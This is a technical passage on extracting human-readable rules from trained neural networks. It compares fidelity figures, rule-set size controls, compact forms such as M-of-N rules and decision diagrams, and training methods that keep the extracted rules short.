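In the tumour-type data, one type accounts for 91.3% of the patients, so a rule set that always predicts it would be right more often than ECLAIRE's, which had an accuracy of 88.9%. Every fidelity figure should therefore come with the fidelity of a rule set that always predicts the same class.

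Using the hidden layers to extract rules helps most when the network has combined its inputs in a way that a tree learner can't find. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand to compute the parity of eight inputs, and gave the extraction methods 150 of the 256 possible inputs. The pedagogical tree failed on the other 106, while DeepRED's rules classified all or almost all of them correctly. With only 75 examples, DeepRED reached more than 90% fidelity. The network's layers combined the inputs step by step, so DeepRED could learn each step separately. The rules were still unreadable, since eight-input parity needs 128 terms in DNF. On an artificial task that suits decision trees, the pedagogical method found the more readable rules.

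### What newer methods change

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, avoid the multiplication by not substituting at all. Their program keeps each layer's rules separate and writes them as a logic program, which a solver can run on any input. For a two-input XOR network with hidden layers of four and two units, it extracts six rules. In plain words, with "A" for a condition on the second hidden layer and "B" and "C" for conditions on the first, they are:

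- if A, then false
- if not A, then true
- if B, then A
- if C, then A
- if both inputs are 0, then B
- if both inputs are 1, then C

Substitution would shorten this to "false if both inputs are 0 or both are 1, otherwise true". Keeping the layers separate saves space only when several rules reuse the same condition. It also makes readers keep track of the intermediate names, which slowed people down in the alien experiments.

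On the ten-feature XOR task, networks with one hidden layer were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate, and the extracted programs were 92.6% to 94% accurate. On a harder version, where the target is the parity of three features, the networks were about 90% to 92% accurate and the programs only 81% to 83%. Eight rules are enough to state that target, and they would have matched the networks on 90% to 92% of inputs. The layered format therefore doesn't remove the errors of the tree learner, which is again C5.0.

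Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network, rather than by counting how often the two agree. In their best case, the network was right on 96.3% of inputs and the rules on 94%, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of inputs.

The program grows in proportion to the size of the network, and Trieu and Son acknowledge that it may be hard to inspect by eye. They instead used it to analyze the network. After counting how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules for the three-feature task, they cut the hidden layer from 128 units to 10, and the smaller network was as accurate as the original.

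Other recent methods mostly change how a program finds candidate rules. *Bern2Edge* (2026) derives them from the shapes of the network's learned activation functions instead of fitting trees to the activations. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) finds which features are enough to determine individual decisions in graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, and then builds general rules from those features. On Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, 77 rules matched the network on 90.7% of test items, while an earlier method needed 318 rules to match it on 78.6%. Both methods had the same limit on tree depth, so better candidates made the rule set shorter and more faithful, although it is still four times too long to read.

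### Controls on size

Most extraction programs have settings that shorten the output, and each removes different rules.

The **minimum samples per split** setting stops a tree from dividing a group with fewer examples than the limit. ECLAIRE is very sensitive to this setting, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to tune it for each task. On MiniBooNE, the best value for ECLAIRE was about 100 examples. REM-D needed a limit of about 3,000 to finish within six hours, which helps explain its low fidelity on that dataset.

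A limit on the tree itself controls its size more directly. TREPAN's limit of 15 splits allows at most 16 leaves, whereas DeepRED's maximum depth of ten allows up to 1,024. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) limits the number of splits and uses learning theory to calculate how many examples are needed for a tree that fits them to probably be close to the network on new inputs too. A smaller limit leaves fewer possible trees, so it requires fewer examples.

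An extraction method can **drop rules** based on their coverage or confidence. Coverage is the share of examples that match a rule's if-part. Confidence is the share of those matching examples that belong to the class the rule predicts. A rule that matches 200 examples and is right on 150 has a confidence of 75%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE could drop the least confident quarter of its intermediate rules with very little loss of fidelity. *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization* (Contreras, Marini and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that turns hidden activations into on-off values and removes rules with low coverage. The method's rules had up to 74% fewer conditions than ECLAIRE's.

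**Using less of the data or the network** also shortens the rule set. With half the training examples, ECLAIRE produced about half as many rules for MiniBooNE and lost less than half a percentage point of fidelity. The network was the same in both cases, so the additional examples caused the extra rules. Zilke and colleagues could remove up to 10% of the inputs without losing much fidelity, which cut the number of conditions by several orders of magnitude.

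**A hard size limit** is the only one of these controls that guarantees a readable size in advance. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) choose the best DNF whose total complexity is at most C, where each term's complexity is one plus its number of conditions. On tic-tac-toe positions, the method reached 100% accuracy at a complexity of 32, which is the complexity of one term for each of the eight winning lines (8 × (1 + 3)). They designed it to learn from correct labels, but it can extract rules from a network if the network's outputs replace those labels.

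There are far too many possible terms to list, so the program generates them as needed:

1. Start with a small pool of terms.
2. Find the best selection from the pool within the budget, allowing fractions of terms to make the calculation fast.
3. Use the solution to put a price on each "true" example and on each unit of budget. An example's price is high if covering it would reduce the error a lot.
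4. Search for a new term that is worth more than it costs, and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then select whole terms from the pool.

Suppose a new term wrongly covers 6 "false" examples, covers 40 "true" ones weighted at 0.5 each, and uses 4 units of budget weighted at 2 each. Its net score is 6 − 20 + 8 = −6, which is negative, so adding the term can improve the selection.

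The cost formula can be adjusted to apply the reading limit directly, with a cost of 1 for every term, a budget of 18 and at most three conditions per term. With up to about two thousand examples and a few hundred yes-or-no features, the program can often prove that its selection is the best possible on those examples. However, the measure it minimises counts a false "true" once for every term that causes it, so the best selection by that measure may not make the fewest wrong predictions. On larger data sets, the program works under a time limit and may miss better terms.

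### Plot fidelity against the number of rules

A single rule set doesn't show whether twice as many rules would help or half as many would do. A curve does, and drawing one takes little extra work:

1. Divide the inputs that the network has labelled into three parts.
2. Extract rules from the first part at several sizes, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rules. Include a set with no rules, only a default.
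3. Measure each set's fidelity on the second part, and plot it against the number of rules. Repeat with other random divisions to see how much the points move.
4. Discard every set for which another set is at least as short and at least as faithful, and better in one of these respects. The sets that remain are *Pareto-efficient*.
5. Within the reading limit, choose the most faithful set. If a shorter one is equally faithful within the random variation, choose that instead.
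6. Measure the chosen set's fidelity on the third part and report that figure.

The third part is necessary because the best of many rule sets scores highest partly by luck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test data, so their fidelity figures are probably slightly too high.

The MAGIC results of Hemker and colleagues can serve as an example, although the points come from different methods instead of one method at several sizes:

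| Method | Rules | Fidelity | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGX, outputs only | 5.0 | 90.4% | yes |
| Bayesian rule sets | 5.8 | 84.6% | no |
| CGX with hidden layers | 7.4 | 91.5% | yes |
| C5.0 | 57.8 | 85.4% | no |
| RIPPER | 152.2 | 91.9% | yes |
| ECLAIRE | 392.2 | 87.4% | no |

RIPPER, a learner that adds one rule at a time, is the most faithful, but it uses about 145 more rules than CGX with hidden layers to gain 0.4 points of fidelity. The sensible choice is the set with seven or eight rules. Without the CGX results, the curve would have suggested that 90% fidelity takes well over a hundred rules, so a curve from one method can overstate how many rules the network requires.

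Fidelity also levels off early for current models. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models trained to classify text and limits the number of variables in the rules, but not the number of rules. With 16 variables, the rules matched the model on at least 90% of test examples in three of six tasks. For film reviews, going from 16 variables to 32 raised agreement by only about one percentage point.

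When the curve is flat, the remaining disagreements may be scattered over many small groups of inputs, each of which needs its own rule. Removing the last few per cent of disagreement could therefore require most of the rules in the exact DNF.

### What the dropped rules can hide

Suppose a network approves most loan applicants over 80 but refuses all those who are also self-employed. Of 10,000 past applicants, 40 are over 80, and ten of these are self-employed. A tree that needs at least 50 examples to make a split can separate the 40 from the rest but cannot divide them further, so it labels them all "approve", the majority answer. A minimum coverage of 0.5% would delete the refusal rule, and a learner with a tight budget would use the three units on a more common case. Confidence pruning would keep the rule if the learner had found it, because the rule has no exceptions.

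Losing the rule lowers fidelity by 0.1 percentage points, too little to see on any of the curves, but an inspector checking for age discrimination would be looking for this rule. Pruning hid many of the nursery admissions network's mistakes in the same way.

TREPAN's extra queries don't automatically solve this. A group that makes up 0.1% of inputs and that the tree always gets wrong has a priority of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A group that makes up 20% and that the tree gets wrong 5% of the time has a priority of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so TREPAN splits the larger group first. With a limit of 15 splits, TREPAN may never reach the small group.

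Rules can also disagree with the network on data unlike the data used to extract them. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves rule sets to imitate networks on three clinical tasks. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar kinds of data but more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. This is an advantage if the rules replace the network, but if the network stays in use, the rules make it look more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of patients than it is.

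An inspector can recover some of what a short set leaves out:

- **Study the disagreements.** At 95% fidelity, 10,000 records contain 500 on which the rules and the network differ. A second rule set, trained to predict where the first one fails, can show what these records have in common. CGX already does this internally to find rules worth adding.
- **Query the groups that matter.** The inspector can generate 1,000 applicants over 80, run the network on them and extract separate rules for that group. If a quarter are self-employed, the refusal rule now covers 250 examples instead of ten.
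- **Keep the dropped rules.** A searchable list of them, with the number of records each one matches, costs the reader of the short set nothing.

The first method can find only behaviour that occurs in the records, and the second works only for groups that someone has thought of in advance.

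## Use a more compact form than a DNF

Writing the rules in a more compact form than a DNF can shorten a rule set without losing any of the network's behaviour, whereas removing rules loses some of it. For example, majority on 21 inputs needs 352,716 terms as a DNF but only one M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of these 21".

No single M-of-N rule can express parity, but a *binary decision diagram* can. This is a flow chart that asks about one input at a time. For three inputs, it has five boxes:

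| Box | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Is x1 true? | go to B | go to C |
| B (even number true so far) | Is x2 true? | go to D | go to E |
| C (odd number true so far) | Is x2 true? | go to E | go to D |
| D (even number true so far) | Is x3 true? | output "false" | output "true" |
| E (odd number true so far) | Is x3 true? | output "true" | output "false" |

For the input 1, 0, 1, a reader goes from A to C to E and ends at "false", since two inputs are true. Each input after the first needs only two boxes, because all that matters about the earlier inputs is whether an odd or even number of them were true. Parity on n inputs takes 2n − 1 boxes. With 20 inputs, that is 39 boxes, compared with 524,288 terms in a DNF.

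### Find counting rules in the weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the rules from their SUBSET search differed only in which conditions they took from one group. For one neuron, the search returned the four ways to choose three conditions from B, C, D and "not E", so "at least 3 of these 4" could replace all four rules. Conditions are interchangeable in this way when they have similar weights. Their M-of-N method therefore starts from the weights:

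1. **Group.** For each hidden and output neuron, merge the closest weights into groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average.** Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. **Drop.** Remove the groups that can never decide whether the neuron reaches its threshold. Then run the training examples and remove any group that made no difference on any of them.
4. **Reset the thresholds.** Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when neurons fire.
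5. **Write the rules.** Each neuron gets one rule, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Replace the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules, unless that would take more than five.

In their worked example, a neuron has four inputs with weights near 1.1 and three with weights near 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. Two of the heavy inputs bring the sum to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold. One heavy input and all four light ones reach only 10.5, so the light inputs never matter and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

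When several groups remain, simplifying takes more work. Another of their neurons fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules are equivalent to this:

- at least 2 of B, C, D and E
- at least 1 of B, C, D and E, and at least 2 of X, Y and Z
- X and Y and Z

The minimum DNF has 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 terms.

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two DNA tasks. The networks had to recognise promoters, short sequences that start gene expression, and splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that cells remove when making proteins. The table compares the rules with the networks on the training examples.

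| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSET: rules, conditions | 322, 1,582 | 364, 1,072 |
| SUBSET: agreement with the network | 87% | 86% |
| M-of-N: agreement with the network | 99% | 93% |
| SUBSET: agreement where the network is wrong | 24% | 38% |
| M-of-N: agreement where the network is wrong | 10% | 31% |

On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks, but SUBSET's rules were not. For promoters, the M-of-N method turned a network with about 3,000 connections into nine rules. Five of the nine still contain numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky". But they were clear enough to show that the network had stopped using the twist of the DNA helix, which the biologists' original rules required.

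Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma applies here too, because the M-of-N rules reproduced only a tenth of the promoter network's mistakes. SUBSET's rules agreed with the network's mistakes more often, perhaps partly because they made more errors overall. Towell and Shavlik think dropping the minor weights removes what the network had overfitted.

A counting rule can be much shorter than a DNF. In one artificial task, the correct answer is "true" when exactly two of six conditions hold. A DNF needs 15 terms of six conditions each, or 90 conditions in total, while the counting rule "at least 2 of these 6, and not at least 3" needs 12. Whenever the M-of-N method learned this task, it extracted the correct rule.

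The method has one large restriction. Towell and Shavlik state that it needs networks like theirs, which they built from existing rules before training and whose weights formed loose groups after training.

### Counting rules for the layers of a deep network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for M-of-N rules in ordinary image classifiers. A convolutional network applies small filters across an image, so each neuron in its first layer depends on a small patch of pixels. For each neuron they studied, the researchers first chose the activation levels at which the neuron and each of its inputs count as "on". They negated the inputs with negative weights and sorted all the inputs by the size of their weights. For every N, they took the top N inputs and tried every M. A neuron with 25 inputs has only 325 such rules, so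 the search is fast, but it can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

The search keeps the rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity,

where the error is the share of examples on which the rule gives the wrong state for the neuron. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the logarithm of the length of the rule's DNF. A larger β favours simpler rules. For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, raising β changed the best rule from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 and then to a single pixel. In DNF, these rules have 1,287 terms, four terms and one. The printed error rates are 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are probably fractions, which would make them 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. Elsewhere, Odense and d'Avila Garcez print an error of 0.013% for a layer whose rules they also list as 98.7% accurate.

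Results differed greatly between layers. The main tests used three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 fully connected units and a final layer that picks the digit.

- **The final layer** was easy to describe in the two networks trained in the usual way. With β = 0.1, the rules were 98.7% accurate at a complexity of 0.06.
- **The fully connected layer** was the hardest to describe in those two networks. Even with no penalty on complexity, the best rules made too many errors. The researchers suggest that many inputs mattered too little to appear in a rule but had a large effect together.
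- **The convolutional layers** fell in between. Simple rules worked better in the network with tanh activations, which level off at both ends, than in the one with ReLUs.
- **The third network** reversed the pattern. It learned its first three layers by reconstructing images, without labels. These layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule of any complexity described the final layer accurately.

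The accuracy figures for the final layer are less impressive than they look, because each rule covers one digit and a rule that always answers "not this digit" is already right about 90% of the time. The conditions also refer to hidden units, so a rule like "at least 2 of units 5, 40 and 97 are on" explains little until someone works out what those units detect. The researchers tested each layer with the network's own activations as inputs, so errors did not build up from layer to layer. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, warns that errors would build up in a full chain of rules, and concludes that generally only the final layer has M-of-N rules that are both simple and accurate.

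Even there, the rules fail to match the network on unusual inputs. The researchers altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them, and the most complex M-of-N rules still classified 376 correctly. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 376 of the images.

### Order, exceptions and names

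A *decision list* is an ordered set of rules in which the first matching rule decides the output. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets one of nine approval rules, unless one of nine exclusion rules also applies. Each rule has three conditions, and no two rules share an input. A decision list can put the nine exclusions first, then the nine approvals, and end with "otherwise refuse". Its 18 rules are within the reading limit.

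A DNF for approvals must combine each approval rule with every way of avoiding all nine exclusions, which takes 9 × 3⁹ = 177,147 terms. A DNF for refusals still takes 3⁹ + 9 = 19,692 terms.

The same function can also be written as "these terms, except those terms". Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback*, used this pattern for rules that predict which changes to a program need no human review. They argue that a reader can understand each rule separately, while a node in a decision tree makes sense only together with the nodes above it. This is true of the exclusions, but a reader who finds a matching approval rule still has to check all of them, whereas with a DNF the reader can stop at the first matching term.

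Finding a good decision list can also be slow. In tests on small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search for M-of-N rules with CORELS, a program that finds the best decision list for given settings. On one layer of a car-evaluation network, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy, and M-of-N rules of similar complexity reached 90.3%. On a promoter network with 25 hidden units, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search finished in 700 seconds.

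Naming a recurring combination of conditions also saves space. The biologists' original promoter rules require contact at two sites, "minus 35" and "minus 10", and a suitable twist of the helix. Each of these three conditions has four alternative patterns, so with the two rules that combine them, the set has 14 rules. Replacing the names with their patterns would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules before removing redundant ones.

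Invented names slowed readers down in the alien experiments, but a biologist already knows what the minus-10 site is. However, training can change what a hidden unit responds to while its name stays the same. Towell and Shavlik found the meanings mostly stable in their networks, but recommend flagging large shifts for review. Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid this problem by building networks from modules that each compute a known logical function exactly, and interpreting the modules instead of the individual hidden units.

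### Formulas with more operators

*Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues, 2023) allows AND, OR, "at least", "at most" and "exactly" in one formula and lets these operators nest. One of its formulas is true when exactly two of a, b, c and d are true, f is true and e is false. The paper measures complexity as the number of conditions plus the number of operators, so this formula has a complexity of eight. The smallest equivalent DNF has six terms with six conditions each.

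Their main example is "at least 3 of 5", which has a complexity of six, while a decision tree for it needs 19 splits. They also report an AND of ORs with 13 clauses and a total length of 29, but that version uses helper variables. Without them, ten clauses of three conditions each are enough, and so are ten DNF terms of three conditions each. The saving over a DNF is therefore modest with five inputs and becomes large only with more.

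The program starts from a random formula and repeatedly makes a small change, such as swapping an operator or adding a condition. It accepts most changes at first, and later only those that don't lower the score. The score is accuracy minus a penalty for complexity. A user can also set a hard limit on complexity. As with Dash and colleagues' method, the user can replace the correct labels with a network's outputs. The search may not find the best formula.

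### Compile the whole network into a diagram

A decision diagram can also be compact for majority. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds the diagram for "at least k of n" as a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. The reader moves down a row when a condition is true and across a column when it is false. "At least 3 of 5" takes 9 boxes, and majority on 21 inputs takes 121.

The diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of the questions. For example, the diagram for the ten-term DNF "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or ... or (x19 and x20)" has 20 boxes if the questions follow the numerical order of the inputs. If all the odd-numbered inputs come first, it has 2,046, because it needs a separate path for every combination of answers to the first ten questions. Finding the best order is NP-hard. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) explains that neither form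 is always shorter, since some functions with short DNFs need huge diagrams in any order.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled whole networks whose inputs and neurons are all either 0 or 1. Their program writes a diagram for each neuron, then follows the network's connections to combine the diagrams into a *sentential decision diagram*, a more general form that can be much smaller. Earlier work had handled only dozens of inputs, but one of their networks takes images of 256 black or white pixels. It distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with 98.7% accuracy on test images. Its diagram has 5,900 nodes, whereas its truth table would have 2²⁵⁶ rows.

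A diagram with 5,900 nodes is too large for a person to read, but software can query it. The researchers found that many pixels have no effect on the output, and that most of the others can change it in only one direction. They also compared two networks that distinguish ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.2% and 96.9% and diagrams of 1,298 and 203 nodes. Averaged over all possible images, altering the first network's answer takes 11.8 pixel changes, and altering the second's takes 3.6. On real test images, the averages are only 4.5 and 2.6.

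These networks were small, and each neuron in the first layer took only nine pixels as input. Zhang and colleagues compiled fully connected networks for ten digits, with weights of +1 or −1, and reached the limit of what they could compile much sooner.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 288 | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 18,864 | 0.8 seconds |
| 36 | 25 | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
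| 64 | 10 | none | stopped after 8 hours |

They handled networks with up to 784 inputs only by restricting the diagram to images that differ from a chosen one in at most six pixels. How a network is wired therefore seems to matter more than how many inputs it has.

Precise weights can also make the diagrams too large. If a neuron's weights are whole numbers, the size of its diagram is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the weights' absolute values and the threshold. Each extra digit of precision can multiply that limit by ten. For single neurons with 256 inputs, Shi and colleagues kept 98.6% accuracy with two digits, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. *QVIP* (2022) concludes that diagram methods can hardly extend to networks whose weights have several bits.

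### Shorter can be harder to read

A short rule may take longer to use than its length suggests. To confirm that "at least 11 of 21" is false, a reader has to find 11 false conditions, and to understand a box in a diagram, the reader has to know which paths lead to it. Darwiche and Marquis warn that the forms most useful to software are unsuitable for human readers. Towell and Shavlik admit that individual SUBSET rules are often easier to understand than individual M-of-N rules, although complete sets of M-of-N rules are usually easier to understand than complete SUBSET sets.

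Researchers disagree on how complex a counting rule is. For a neuron with 21 inputs, Odense and d'Avila Garcez's measure gives "at least 11 of 21" a complexity of 1, the maximum, because it is based on the length of the rule's DNF. Rosenberg and colleagues' measure gives the same rule a complexity of 22, which is low for a function of 21 inputs. Rosenberg and colleagues' measure is closer to the work a reader does, since a reader can use the rule without expanding it. But the limit of three conditions per rule comes from tests of AND-rules, so counting rules need their own test with readers.

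Counting rules make what-if questions easier for a reader to answer. If 13 of the 21 inputs are true, a reader can see that changing any two inputs won't alter the output. The choice of form also determines which questions software can answer quickly. In the table, which is based on Darwiche and Marquis, "yes" means that a question can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the rule set or diagram, and "no" means that it can't be unless P = NP. The diagrams test the inputs in the same order on every path.

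| Question | DNF | DNF of all prime implicants | AND of ORs | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the output ever be "true"? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Is the output always "true"? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Do certain conditions guarantee "true"? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Do certain conditions guarantee "false"? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Do two rule sets compute the same function? | no | yes | no | yes |
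| How many inputs give "true"? | no | no | no | yes |

An auditor with a DNF for loan approvals can easily check whether the network refuses every self-employed applicant over 80, because every term must then contradict at least one of those two conditions. Checking whether the network approves all of them is hard, because many terms may each cover part of the group. M-of-N rules joined by OR have the same strengths and weaknesses. The auditor can therefore use two forms, a short one to read and a diagram to query, provided that both match the network.

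### Choose a form from the pattern in the DNF

An overlong DNF often contains a pattern that suggests a more compact form. A good way to find the pattern is to start by sorting the terms by length and counting how often each condition and each pair of conditions occurs.

| Pattern in the DNF | Form to try |
|---|---|
| Terms of equal length that list nearly every way to choose M conditions from one group | M-of-N rule |
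| Terms that mention a whole group, always with the same number of conditions negated | "exactly M of N" |
| Terms that take one condition from each of several groups | rules for the other class, or an AND of ORs |
| A few positive combinations, each repeated with many different sets of negated conditions | "except" clause or decision list |
| One combination that recurs in many terms | named concept, if readers know the name |
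| Terms that mention nearly every input and won't merge | decision diagram |
| No visible pattern | approximate DNF for reading, diagram for queries |

The compact rule also needs to be checked against the DNF. For example, "at least 3 of 6" stands for 20 terms. If the DNF lacks one of them, "a and b and c", the two differ on one row out of 64, the one where a, b and c are true and the other three are false. Running the network on that row shows whether it is a real exception, which belongs in an "except" clause, or a term the extraction program missed.

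## Train the network so that its rules stay short

The methods so far start from a network that is already trained. Someone who controls the training can instead produce a network that short rules can describe, usually by giving each unit few inputs. A unit with k yes-or-no inputs has a truth table of 2ᵏ rows, so by the pairing argument its DNF never needs more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ terms. That limit is about 537 million terms for 30 inputs but only eight for four inputs (six if the unit is a single neuron), and with four inputs a program can find the minimum DNF immediately.

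The limit holds only if the unit and its inputs are either on or off. Ordinary hidden units take intermediate values, so most of these methods also push the units towards two or a few values.

### Prune the network before extraction

The 1995 system *NeuroRule*, by Lu, Setiono and Liu, is a different method from the 2026 one with the same name. It removes connections from a trained network before extracting any rules:

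1. Train the network with a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero.
2. Remove each connection from an input to a hidden unit if its weight, multiplied by the hidden unit's weight to the output, is too small to matter. Remove weak connections to the output as well. If none is weak enough, remove the input connection with the smallest product.
3. Retrain, and repeat until accuracy would fall below a chosen level, here 90%.

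In the main example, the network sorted invented people into two groups. Membership of Group A depended only on age and salary, with a different salary range for each of three age bands. The data also included seven other attributes, such as car make and postcode, and all nine became 86 yes-or-no inputs. The paper reports 386 initial connections, although its formula gives 356. Pruning left 17 connections, seven inputs and three of the four hidden units. A DNF rule over seven yes-or-no inputs never needs more than 64 terms.

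The hidden units still had continuous activations, so *NeuroRule* grouped them into three values for the first unit, two for the second and three for the third, and checked that the network stayed accurate. That left 18 combinations to tabulate. Replacing the hidden-unit values with conditions on the inputs gave five rules for Group A, one of which required an impossible age.

The four remaining rules match the true definition of the group, but one is redundant. It covers people aged up to 40 who earn less than 100,000 and receive no commission. In these data, people receive no commission exactly when they earn at least 75,000, so two other rules already cover everyone it matches. C4.5rules, which learned directly from the data, produced 18 rules for the two groups.

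Pruning limited accuracy on the harder tasks. On five of the eight tasks, pruning continued until training accuracy was between 90.1% and 91.9%, so the 90% limit largely determined the network's accuracy. On four of those five, C4.5 was more accurate on new data, by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. A higher limit would keep more connections and probably produce more rules.

### Retrain for sparse connections and on-off units

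DeepRED had recovered eight-input parity from a network its developers wired by hand. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) could not repeat this with a fully connected network of the same shape that had learned parity by ordinary training. Describing its first hidden layer required rules that used most of the inputs. The researchers therefore tried to make trained networks more like the hand-wired one.

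The pruning method removes connections one at a time, starting where the network is most densely connected. It retrains the network after each removal and restores the connection if accuracy has fallen by more than 1%. A separate step, *polarisation*, adds a training penalty that pushes each hidden unit's activation towards −1 or +1.

The researchers tested both steps on 20 Boolean functions with six to fourteen inputs. One function was:

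- x1 and x3 and x5, or
- x2 and not x0 and not x3 and not x4 and not x5

Before retraining, DeepRED's rules for a single hidden unit had up to five terms. Substituting them gives five distinct terms for the whole function, four of which split "x1 and x3 and x5" into overlapping cases. After retraining, each condition on the first hidden layer needed one term with at most two conditions, and substitution gives only the two terms above. Both rule sets compute the same function, so the three extra terms came from how the original network spread the function over its units.

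Pruning connections and polarising units work against each other. Pruning alone removed the most connections, but the remaining units then used more of their activation range, so rules that treated them as switches were much less accurate. Polarising first fixed this, but far fewer connections could then be removed.

Retraining also helped when DeepRED was given only part of the truth table. With a quarter of the rows, rules from the pruned networks outperformed a tree learned directly from inputs and outputs on 16 of the 20 functions. The rules still failed on parity, with an accuracy of 50% or less on unseen rows. González and colleagues warn that some networks cannot be polarised without losing accuracy.

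### Build the network from small truth tables

TT-rules, the method of Benamira and colleagues, builds its network from small blocks, each with one yes-or-no output and at most nine yes-or-no inputs. The number of inputs is fixed before training. Inside a block, training can use ordinary weights and intermediate values. Afterwards, a program runs each block on every combination of its inputs, at most 512, to build a complete truth table, then uses Quine–McCluskey to find the shortest DNF. The table in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) can lack rows because it comes from a sample of data.

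Each block then slides along the list of features and produces one "rule" at each position, though each of these rules is a whole DNF with up to 256 terms. The rules add or subtract points, and the network predicts "yes" if the total is positive.

Two steps shorten the rules. The first marks truth-table rows that describe impossible inputs, such as a person born in both the US and the UK, so that Quine–McCluskey can ignore them. This doesn't change predictions for any real input. When two blocks have nearly identical or nearly opposite truth tables, the second step removes one of them. The shortened rules may then give different predictions from the trained network.

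Benamira and colleagues report the total size of the rules before and after these steps, but not the number of rules before them.

| Data set | Size before | Size after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 909 | 673 | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 343 | 155 | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes (readmission) | about 22,000 | about 15,000 | 57.4% | 56.5% |

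The settings in Benamira and colleagues' appendix allow at most 200 rules for income and 60 for Compas. The compact networks ended with 130 rules for income and 13 for Compas, partly because their final layer leaves many blocks unused. The next table compares them with larger TT-rules networks and with a weighted rule model that another program learned directly from the data.

| Data set | TT-rules, large: rules, accuracy | TT-rules, compact: rules, accuracy | Learned directly: rules, accuracy |
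|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 42, 68.7% | 13, 66.4% | 16, 68.5% |
| Adult income | 288, 85.1% | 130, 84.2% | 16, 85.2% |
| Home loans | 807, 73.3% | 82, 72.7% | 104, 73.2% |

Only the compact Compas network has fewer than 18 rules, and its rules average about 12 logical operations each, compared with more than 100 in the large Compas network. For income, the directly learned model matched the large network with one eighteenth as many rules. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the directly learned model offers the better trade-off, but point out that it can't handle more than two classes or the largest data sets. On gene data with 23,689 features, TT-rules did produce a model, but it had 9,472 rules.

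A small income model was readable enough to make one fault easy to find. One of its rules depends on whether the person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, and can only lower the score. Benamira and colleagues conclude that the model would probably do badly in South America.

### Read the rules off the weights

*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer, TELL, whose rules can be read from its weights without a truth table. Every weight must be zero or positive, and an input gets a negated copy where a rule may need one. Turning on an input can then never turn off the output, so each rule is a minimal set of inputs whose weights together reach the threshold. In an example from AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a three-input neuron with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5 computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)".

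This is the same search that SUBSET used in the 1990s. The sign restriction makes the rules easy to find but doesn't shorten them. A TELL unit with 21 equal weights can still compute majority, which takes 352,716 terms in DNF. Short rules have to come from the weight penalty and pruning, which TELL also uses. Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that extraction takes exponential time in the worst case.

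On an artificial task with two rules, the best of 15 TELL networks recovered both, with thresholds within 0.02 of the true ones. On real data, TELL's rules matched the network with F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false positives, of 95% to almost 100%. The match is imperfect partly because the layer learns each class separately, so the rules for two classes can both hold while the network outputs only one. Ragno and colleagues report a perfect match for each output taken alone. They don't give the number of rules for the real data sets, so it is unclear whether those rule sets are short enough to read.

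*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) builds the whole network from soft AND and OR units. An AND unit requires inputs with weights near 1, requires the negation of inputs with weights near −1, and ignores inputs with a weight of 0. When trained on finished tic-tac-toe boards, the network learned the winning lines.

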